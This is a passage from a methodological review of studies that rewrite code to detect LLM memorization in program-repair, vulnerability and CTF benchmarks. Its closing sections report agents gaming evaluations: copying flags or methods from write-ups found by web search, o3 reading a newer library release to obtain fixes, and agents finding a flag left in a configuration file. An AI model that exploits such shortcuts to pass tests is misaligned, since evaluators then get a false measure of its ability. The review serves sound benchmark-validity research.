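In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) tested eight rewrites separately. They started from 164 small Java programs into which earlier researchers had inserted bugs, and produced 1,450 rewritten versions. They removed any version in which the rewrite had altered the faulty line, and updated the line numbers by hand. They tested five models, all versions of PLBART and CodeT5 fine-tuned for repair, and each model generated ten patches per bug. A bug counted as repaired if any patch passed the tests.

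The scores need correcting before they can be compared. For a model that repaired k of n bugs, the paper appears to print k/(n + k) instead of k/n. For a set of seven bugs, it prints 12.5%, 22.22% and 30.0%, which are 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, but repairing one, two or three of seven would give 14.3%, 28.6% and 42.9%. The other scores fit the same formula if three of the sets contained slightly fewer bugs than stated. Solving for k gives the number of bugs repaired, and the last column below shows how the total for all five models changed.

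| Rewrite | Example | Printed change, by model | Recalculated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | `temp` becomes `count` | −57% to −51% | −59% |
| Add an error handler | `int r = f(s);` goes inside `try { }` | −43% to −10% | −31% |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | `a == b` becomes `b == a` | −14% to −7% | −12% |
| Convert a loop | `for` becomes `while` | −17% to −5% | −11% |
| Rename the method | `compute` becomes `calculate` | −8% to −3% | −7% |
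| Add a log message | Print "log" at the start | −10% to +2% | −5% |
| Rename a parameter | `x` becomes `val` | −6% to +5% | −1% |
| Invert a true/false variable | `true` becomes `false`, and later uses are negated | −44% to +78% | Too few bugs |

The correction makes the largest drop slightly larger but does not change the order of the main results. Renaming one local variable eliminated more than half of the models' repairs, while renaming one parameter had almost no effect, even though the researchers chose both kinds of name with the same method, which selects natural-sounding words. The researchers suggest that fine-tuned models rely on familiar patterns of names, but that would not explain why parameters matter so much less. The local-variable and parameter sets contain different programs, which may account for some of the gap. A fault in the rewritten programs could also cause it,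 so somebody should repeat the comparison before relying on it.

The error handlers raise a similar doubt. In the paper's example, the line `int r = f(s);` moves inside the handler's braces. In Java, `r` no longer exists after the closing brace, so any later line that uses it will not compile. The handler can also hide errors, as the one on the login page did. Rabbi and Yang applied rewrites only where the syntax allowed them, but they do not report testing every rewritten program with the correct repair in place. If the rewrites broke some programs, no patch to the faulty line could have passed, and part of the 31% fall would not be due to the models.

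The experiment also shows why tests matter in scoring. Rabbi and Yang calculated CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a patch resembles the reference repair. Renaming local variables changed the score by less than one point for every model, even though the number of working repairs fell by more than half.

### Which falls can be compared

The three experiments that report paired results differ in almost every part of the task:

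| | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Rabbi and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Real vulnerabilities | Real bugs | Bugs inserted into small programs |
| Location given | Exact lines | The function only | Exact lines |
| Patches per fault | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Final judgement | A person | A person | Tests |
| Fall in repairs | 47% with both rewrites | 49% with five rewrites | 1% to 59% with one rewrite |

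The similar figures of 47% and 49% don't show that rewriting affects vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs equally. Marking the faulty lines raised the number of repairs on Defects4J-Trans by about half, so Li and colleagues might have measured a different fall if they had given the location in both conditions. The 47% is also a total for systems with very different results. Codex lost 15% of its repairs, while fine-tuned InCoder lost 56%.

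Comparisons within one experiment are safer because the task and scoring stay the same. Renaming hurt performance more overall than restructuring on VJBench-trans, and it also did so for the agent that searched for crashes in the CyberGym projects. The HEJ-Robust results suggest that the effect of renaming depends heavily on which name changes.

In all three experiments, the models could not run the patches they wrote. A current agent can compile its patch, run the tests and try again, so it would soon discover that editing code that never runs has no effect. The drops in performance measured here may therefore be larger than an agent's would be, though an agent that sees only the tests could still stop at an incorrect patch that passes them.

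## What a fall in score shows about memorization

If an agent solves 80% of a set of original challenges and 65% of the rewritten versions, the paired drop is 15 percentage points. Memorization is one of several possible reasons for the drop.

### Six explanations for a paired drop

| Explanation | Why the score falls | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall | The model no longer connects the program with a solution it memorized | Compare challenges the model may have seen with ones it cannot have seen |
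| Harder code | The rewrite removes helpful names or adds steps | Test a model whose training ended before the challenge existed |
| Unfamiliar style | The code is no more complex but looks unlike what programmers write | Use only rewrites that people rate as natural |
| Exhausted budget | The agent spends more tokens on reading and stops before it has an answer | Raise the limit until the scores on both versions level off |
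| Faulty rewrite | The weakness has gone, or the label no longer matches the code | Run the reference solution and check the labels |
| Chance | The agent would have failed some of the originals on a second attempt | Run both versions several times |

Several of these causes can act together. An agent that remembers a solution needs few tokens to carry it out, so one that has lost that memory could run out of tokens. Lost recall could therefore have contributed to the failures in the Evolve-CTF experiment, even though nearly all of them came from the token limit.

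### Why the score may not fall

A model can have memorized many solutions and still show almost no drop. Suppose it can recall the solutions to a share r of the challenges and always succeeds on those. It solves each of the others by analysis, with probability a. Its score on the originals is r + (1 − r)a. If the rewrite removes all recall and makes nothing harder, the score becomes a, so

paired drop = r + (1 − r)a − a = r(1 − a).

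Suppose a model recalls half the solutions, so r = 0.5. If it can solve 20% of challenges by analysis, its score drops by 40 points. If it can solve 90% by analysis, its score drops by only 5 points, although it has memorized just as much. A stronger model may therefore show a smaller drop simply because it can solve more challenges without recall.

The drop also shrinks if the rewrite leaves recognizable cues, such as a page heading or an old library version. If the model still recognizes a share k of its memorized challenges, the drop is r(1 − k)(1 − a). When k is close to 1, the drop is close to zero even if the model has memorized many challenges.

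### Models trained on the answers

*RUSTMIZAN* describes an experiment in which the researchers knew the models had seen the answers because they had trained the models on them. They fine-tuned each of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for ten passes over the original programs and labels. They tested each model before and after this training on the original programs and on the neutral, misleading and Rust-specific rewrites.

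Training raised line F1 on the originals by 47 to 72 points. The neutral and misleading rewrites then cut it by 44 to 77 points, and the paper concludes that such rewrites can counteract contamination. For line numbers, the result is clear. The other three scores complicate it, as the results for Qwen2.5-Coder (in percent) illustrate:

| Question | Before training, original code | After training, original code | After training, misleading rewrites |
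|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable or not, accuracy | 52.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Class, F1 | 2.5 | 89.5 | 86.8 |
| Function, F1 | 3.5 | 82.1 | 50.0 |

The trained model still classified every rewritten program correctly as vulnerable or patched, and it named the type of weakness almost as well as before. The trained Qwen3-4B also kept its accuracy, scoring 94.7% on the originals and 95.9% on the misleading rewrites. An evaluator who asked only whether each program was vulnerable would have found no drop in these two models, even though both were known to have trained on every answer. Llama's accuracy, however, fell from 80.8% to 65.6%.

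The scoring explains much of this pattern. A line counts as correct only if the model gives its exact number, and a function only if the model gives its exact signature. A model that recites the old labels loses points wherever the rewrite changed the correct answer. The rewrite doesn't change the "vulnerable" label or the weakness type, so reciting those still earns points.

Some of the improvement could be real skill, since the researchers tested the models only on their training programs and rewrites of those programs. But the larger models in the main experiment reached at most 64.7% accuracy, so it is hard to believe that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to get every answer right from 42 vulnerabilities without memorizing them.

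The experiment also affects how to interpret the small changes in line F1 that *RUSTMIZAN* measured for four larger models. It shows that neutral rewrites would reveal a model that had memorized the benchmark's line numbers. They may not reveal a model that learned about a vulnerability from a public advisory, which need not contain those numbers. The Rust-specific rewrites are even weaker evidence, because after training, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 82.0% on functions and 90.1% on classes in that set, almost the same as on the originals. *RUSTMIZAN* describes these rewrites as better suited to testing robustness than to counteracting contamination, yet it also cites their small effect on the larger models as a sign that contamination was absent.

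At least one of those larger models had memorized information about a library it was tested on. The researchers searched a small sample of the logs and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, while examining the Rust library smallvec, had produced a vulnerability's public identifier, CVE-2018-20991, along with its affected version and a suspected location. None of this was in the prompt. The identifier is not among the 42 in the paper's results, so the model had apparently memorized a different flaw in the same library. This may not have helped with the answer, and an average score could not have revealed the memorization whether it helped or not.

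### Choosing challenges that a model has already solved

Evaluators often rewrite only the challenges that a model has solved, because a model cannot do worse on one it already fails. If they also count those first successes as the original score, the score will tend to fall on a second run even if the challenges are unchanged.

If an evaluator keeps only the challenges an agent has solved, the agent's score can fall on a second run even when the challenges are unchanged. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 challenges once each, with a 0.7 chance of solving each one. It solves 70, and the evaluator keeps those, so the original score on the selected set is 100%. When the evaluator runs the same 70 challenges again, the agent still has a 0.7 chance on each and solves about 49, so its score drops 30 points to 70%.

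The missing successes are among the 30 challenges that the evaluator discarded. The agent would solve about 21 of them on a second attempt, so its overall total would remain about 70.

The size of the effect depends on how consistent the agent is. If the agent has a 0.9 chance of solving each challenge in one half of the set and a 0.1 chance in the other, most of its successes come from the easier half. An unchanged re-run of the solved challenges would then score 82% on average, an apparent fall of 18 points. If the chance for every challenge is either 0 or 1, the score does not fall.

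The remedy is to run the selected originals again and compare the rewrites with that second run. Zhu and colleagues did this with CyberGym projects. GPT-5.6 Sol had previously solved all the selected tasks, but its success rate on the unchanged code was 63.3% in the second run. Different settings may explain part of the gap.

In their reverse-engineering tests with new titles and descriptions, Benkraouda and colleagues used the first successes as their baseline. They ran each challenge once, report no second run of the unchanged challenges, and leave the variation between runs to future work. Their largest drop was 30 points, for GPT-5 on the NYU challenges with new titles. The invented example produces the same drop with no edit. This does not show that the new titles had no effect, because GPT-5's true chance of repeating its successes is unknown.

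Selection could also explain why the drops were larger on the NYU challenges than on picoCTF, because successes on harder challenges are probably less repeatable. It also fits the finding that each model lost about as many NYU challenges with new titles as with new descriptions, even though these are different edits.

Another of the paper's experiments allows a rough check. If a challenge has a fixed chance p of being solved, a success followed by a failure has probability p(1 − p), and so does a failure followed by a success. Across two identical runs, the agent should therefore solve about as many challenges only in the first run as only in the second.

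When re-run with a budget of $5 instead of $3, Opus 4.7 solved about four of the 28 challenges it had failed (14%). With new titles, it lost only about three of its earlier successes across the two collections. GPT-5 solved about four of 38 earlier failures with a larger budget or more planning rounds, and lost about seven successes with new titles. The extra budget and planning rounds probably caused some of the new solves, so these counts may overstate how much results vary between identical runs. Even so, that variation could account for all of Opus's drop and perhaps half of GPT-5's.

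### Subtracting the drop on newer challenges

Running the originals again accounts for selection, but the rewritten code may still be harder to work with. An evaluator can estimate that extra difficulty by rewriting challenges that the model cannot have memorized because they appeared after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Any drop in score on these newer challenges should come from causes other than memory. Subtracting it from the drop on older, public challenges estimates how much of that drop comes from lost recall.

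The figures in this example are invented:

| Challenges | Original | Rewritten | Paired drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and public | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Newer than the training cutoff | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The estimate is 20 − 8 = 12 points. It depends on four assumptions:

- The model has not seen the newer challenges or their solutions. A stated cutoff may omit later training, and a new challenge may reuse an old one.
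- Rewriting makes both groups harder by the same amount.
- The evaluator chose, ran and scored both groups in the same way, including the budget and any selection by earlier success.
- The rewrites remove recall of the older challenges. If some recall survives, the estimate is too low.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, partly because "the same amount" can mean the same number of points or the same percentage of the original score. The newer challenges lost 8 points, which was 16% of their original score. If rewriting also lowers the score on the older challenges by 16%, it accounts for 12.8 of the 20 points lost there and leaves 7.2 for lost recall. Subtracting 8 points instead leaves 12. Choosing newer challenges with about the same original score as the older ones would bring the two results closer together, but memory may already have raised a model's score on the older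 challenges.

The estimate also combines the random error in four scores. If each score came from 100 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error would be about ±19 points, so an estimate of 12 points would be compatible with no memorization. Repeated attempts on the same challenges would narrow the margin.

### Repairing older and newer bugs

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. The study rewrote code from two collections of bugs in real Java programs. Defects4J contains 854 older bugs, which researchers have used for years. GitBug-Java contains 199 bugs from January to October 2023, and the study kept the 155 that lay within a single function.

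The rewriting tool made nine kinds of change that people had rated as natural in earlier research. It gave functions, parameters and variables new names with similar meanings, converted loops, swapped the branches of conditions, and made other small edits, such as turning `a > b` into `b < a`. Because the changes were natural, unfamiliar style is a less likely explanation for any fall in score.

Each model received the faulty function, its documentation, a failing test and the resulting error trace. The researchers prompted it ten times with the original and ten times with the rewritten version. A prompt succeeded if at least one of the suggested patches passed all the tests. Nobody checked whether the passing patches were actually correct, so the scores may include wrong repairs.

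All seven models did worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs, by between 4.0 and 16.0 points. For three of them, the paper also reports results on GitBug-Java. The last column below subtracts one fall from the other, and a negative fall is a rise:

| Model | Fall on Defects4J, points | Fall on GitBug-Java, points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | −0.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 |
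| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 8.7 | −2.9 |

The results for Claude and GPT-4o fit memorization of the older bugs, but GPT-4o mini shows the opposite pattern. The newer collection, GitBug-Java, is also too small to settle the question. Its scores cover only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini, and none of the three changes in score was statistically significant.

Many of the GitBug-Java bugs may also have been in the models' training data. The paper says at one point that the bugs come after the training cutoffs, but elsewhere it gives cutoffs of October 2023 for the two GPT models and about November 2023 for Claude, and the bugs date from January to October 2023. If the models did see them, the comparison underestimates the effect of memorization.

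De Koning and colleagues also introduced a selection effect by counting only the bugs that a model had repaired from at least one of its ten original prompts. The effect is small for a bug with a 70% chance of repair, which would almost never fail ten times in a row, but large for a weak model. StarCoder2, the weakest, scored 13.9% on the originals and 6.1% on the rewrites, over 36 bugs. If every bug had the same true chance of repair, about 7.6%, this selection would raise the average score on the originals to 13.9%. Re-running the unchanged prompts would then give a score of about 7.6%, so selection alone would account for 6.3 points of the 7.8-point fall.

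Selection probably explains much less of the fall for the stronger models. The falls were also largest on bugs that a model had repaired most reliably. The paper presents this as a sign of fragility, but chance also contributes, because the score of a bug repaired from all ten original prompts can only stay the same or fall.

Some individual falls are too large to be due to chance. Claude repaired the bug Jsoup-15 from all ten original prompts and from none of the ten rewritten ones. If Claude were equally likely to repair the bug in both versions, the probability of this result would be at most about one in a million. It would still be very unlikely to occur even once among the hundreds of bugs in the study. The rewrite may have made this bug harder to repair, or it may have contained a fault. Running the developers' own repair on the rewritten program would help rule out a fault.

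### How probable the model finds the original code

If lost recall causes the falls, they should be largest on programs for which there is separate evidence of memorization. De Koning and colleagues tested this with negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the measure for a token xᵢ is

NLL(xᵢ) = −log p(xᵢ | the tokens before it).

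With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one it gave a probability of 0.1 scores about 2.3. The researchers averaged the scores over the original file that contained each bug. A low average means the model predicted the code well, which could be because it had memorized the file. The calculation requires the model's token probabilities, so they could do it only for the four open models.

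Several results fit memorization. When the bugs were sorted into five groups by how predictable their code was, the average fall in repairs was largest in the most predictable group for all four models. For Gemma-2-27B, many of the highly predictable bugs came from the Lang and Math projects. Projects in the older version of Defects4J also tended to have more predictable code and larger falls.

The relation is fairly weak, however. The rank correlation between surprise and change in score was 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma-2 and 0.40 for StarCoder2, where 1 would mean that both measures put the bugs in exactly the same order. StarCoder2's value missed the usual threshold for statistical significance because it was based on so few bugs.

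These correlations cover only the more predictable half of the bugs. For Gemma-2, Mistral and StarCoder2, the falls in score grew again among the least predictable bugs, which memorization would not explain. The researchers suggest that models are uncertain about unfamiliar code and therefore sensitive to small changes. That is plausible, but it means a large fall can occur with either very familiar or very unfamiliar code.

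A model can predict simple, repetitive code that it has never seen, so predictable code is not necessarily memorized. The model may also repair bugs in such code more often, which leaves its score more room to fall after a rewrite. The reported correlations do not adjust for the original success rate. Comparing bugs with similar original scores would remove that explanation. De Koning and colleagues treat the measure as supporting evidence rather than proof.

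For Claude and GPT-4o, the change most consistently linked to falls in score was turning a chain of `else if` conditions into nested ones. Renaming alone had a clear effect only on Gemma-2. Nested conditions look less like the memorized text but are also harder to follow, so the falls could reflect lost recall, harder code, or both.

### New challenges from live competitions

Live competitions are a good source of newer challenges, and Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents on them. Registering each agent as a team would have distorted the scoreboard, but if the agents shared an account, a challenge that one had solved would appear solved to the others. CTFusion therefore puts a server between the agents and the competition. The server keeps a separate record for each agent, sends the competition only the first correct flag for each challenge, and checks later submissions itself.

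They entered five competitions in 2025 with three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each running in two agent systems. A challenge counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. All six combinations did worse on the live challenges than on 180 from the NYU collection:

| Model | Agent system | Live challenges | NYU challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
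| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.66% | 19.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 14.44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.11% | 12.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.11% | 10.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.82% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.68% | 12.78% |

The gap is consistent, but harder challenges would also produce a consistent gap. The NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, before any of the three models' cutoffs, so all three models could have memorized them. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime, a website that lists competitions, assigns to whole events. The weights were broadly similar, but an event's weight is a poor measure of how hard its individual challenges are, and the researchers say they cannot separate difficulty from contamination.

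Their comparison includes only original challenges. An evaluator could also rewrite the live ones, test the agent on both versions before solutions appear, and subtract the drop in score on the live challenges from the drop on the NYU set. The two collections would then not need to be equally difficult, though rewriting would still have to affect them equally. If the agent solves only 5% of the live challenges, its score can drop by at most 5 points, so the evaluator would need a stronger agent or easier competitions. Competitors also usually publish their solutions soon after the event, so the challenges would be new only to models trained before it.

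### When the agent can search the internet

Internet access can make a rewrite useless as a test of memory. Suppose an evaluator renames a login page, changes its `username` field to `handle`, and replaces the flag, but leaves an unusual page heading unchanged. The agent searches for the heading, finds a write-up of the original challenge, and collects the new flag by changing the field name in the published SQL injection exploit. The solve rate does not fall, although the agent relied entirely on somebody else's solution.

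Replacing the flag blocks the simplest kind of cheating. Most of the cheating attempts in Lee and colleagues' web-search experiment copied a flag, and the old flags would have failed on a rewritten challenge. In the rest, the agent found a write-up and used its method, which would still work after a behaviour-preserving rewrite.

A score can also fall because of search rather than training. If an agent can find a write-up of the original challenge by searching for its title, but finds nothing under the rewritten title, its score falls because it can no longer look up the answer. This would happen even to a model with no memory of the challenge. CAISI therefore distinguishes solutions that an agent finds during a test from contamination of its training data. An agent can look up solutions even to challenges published after the model's release.

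Blocking search engines is not enough for tests on open-source software. CAISI allowed agents internet access in a software-repair benchmark so they could install required packages. OpenAI's o3 used that access to read a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix, and CAISI confirmed two solutions obtained this way. An agent looking for a vulnerability could do the same by downloading the patched release and comparing it with the rewritten code. New names and inserted comments would add irrelevant differences, but the agent might still notice the missing check. An evaluator can prevent this by supplying the packages in advance and disconnecting the test environment from the internet.

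Solutions may also be inside the test environment. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file left there by mistake. Disconnecting the network would not have helped, and neither would rewriting the program unless the evaluator also changed the flag.

Blocking all searches removes a legitimate part of the work, since human competitors routinely look up techniques. On the NYU challenge "target_practice", the agent with web search looked up common types of challenge and read a general guide. It then found a function that prints the flag and entered that function's address to make the program run it. The same agent system without web search solved the challenge in the same way. An offline copy of general documentation would give agents this kind of help without giving them access to write-ups.
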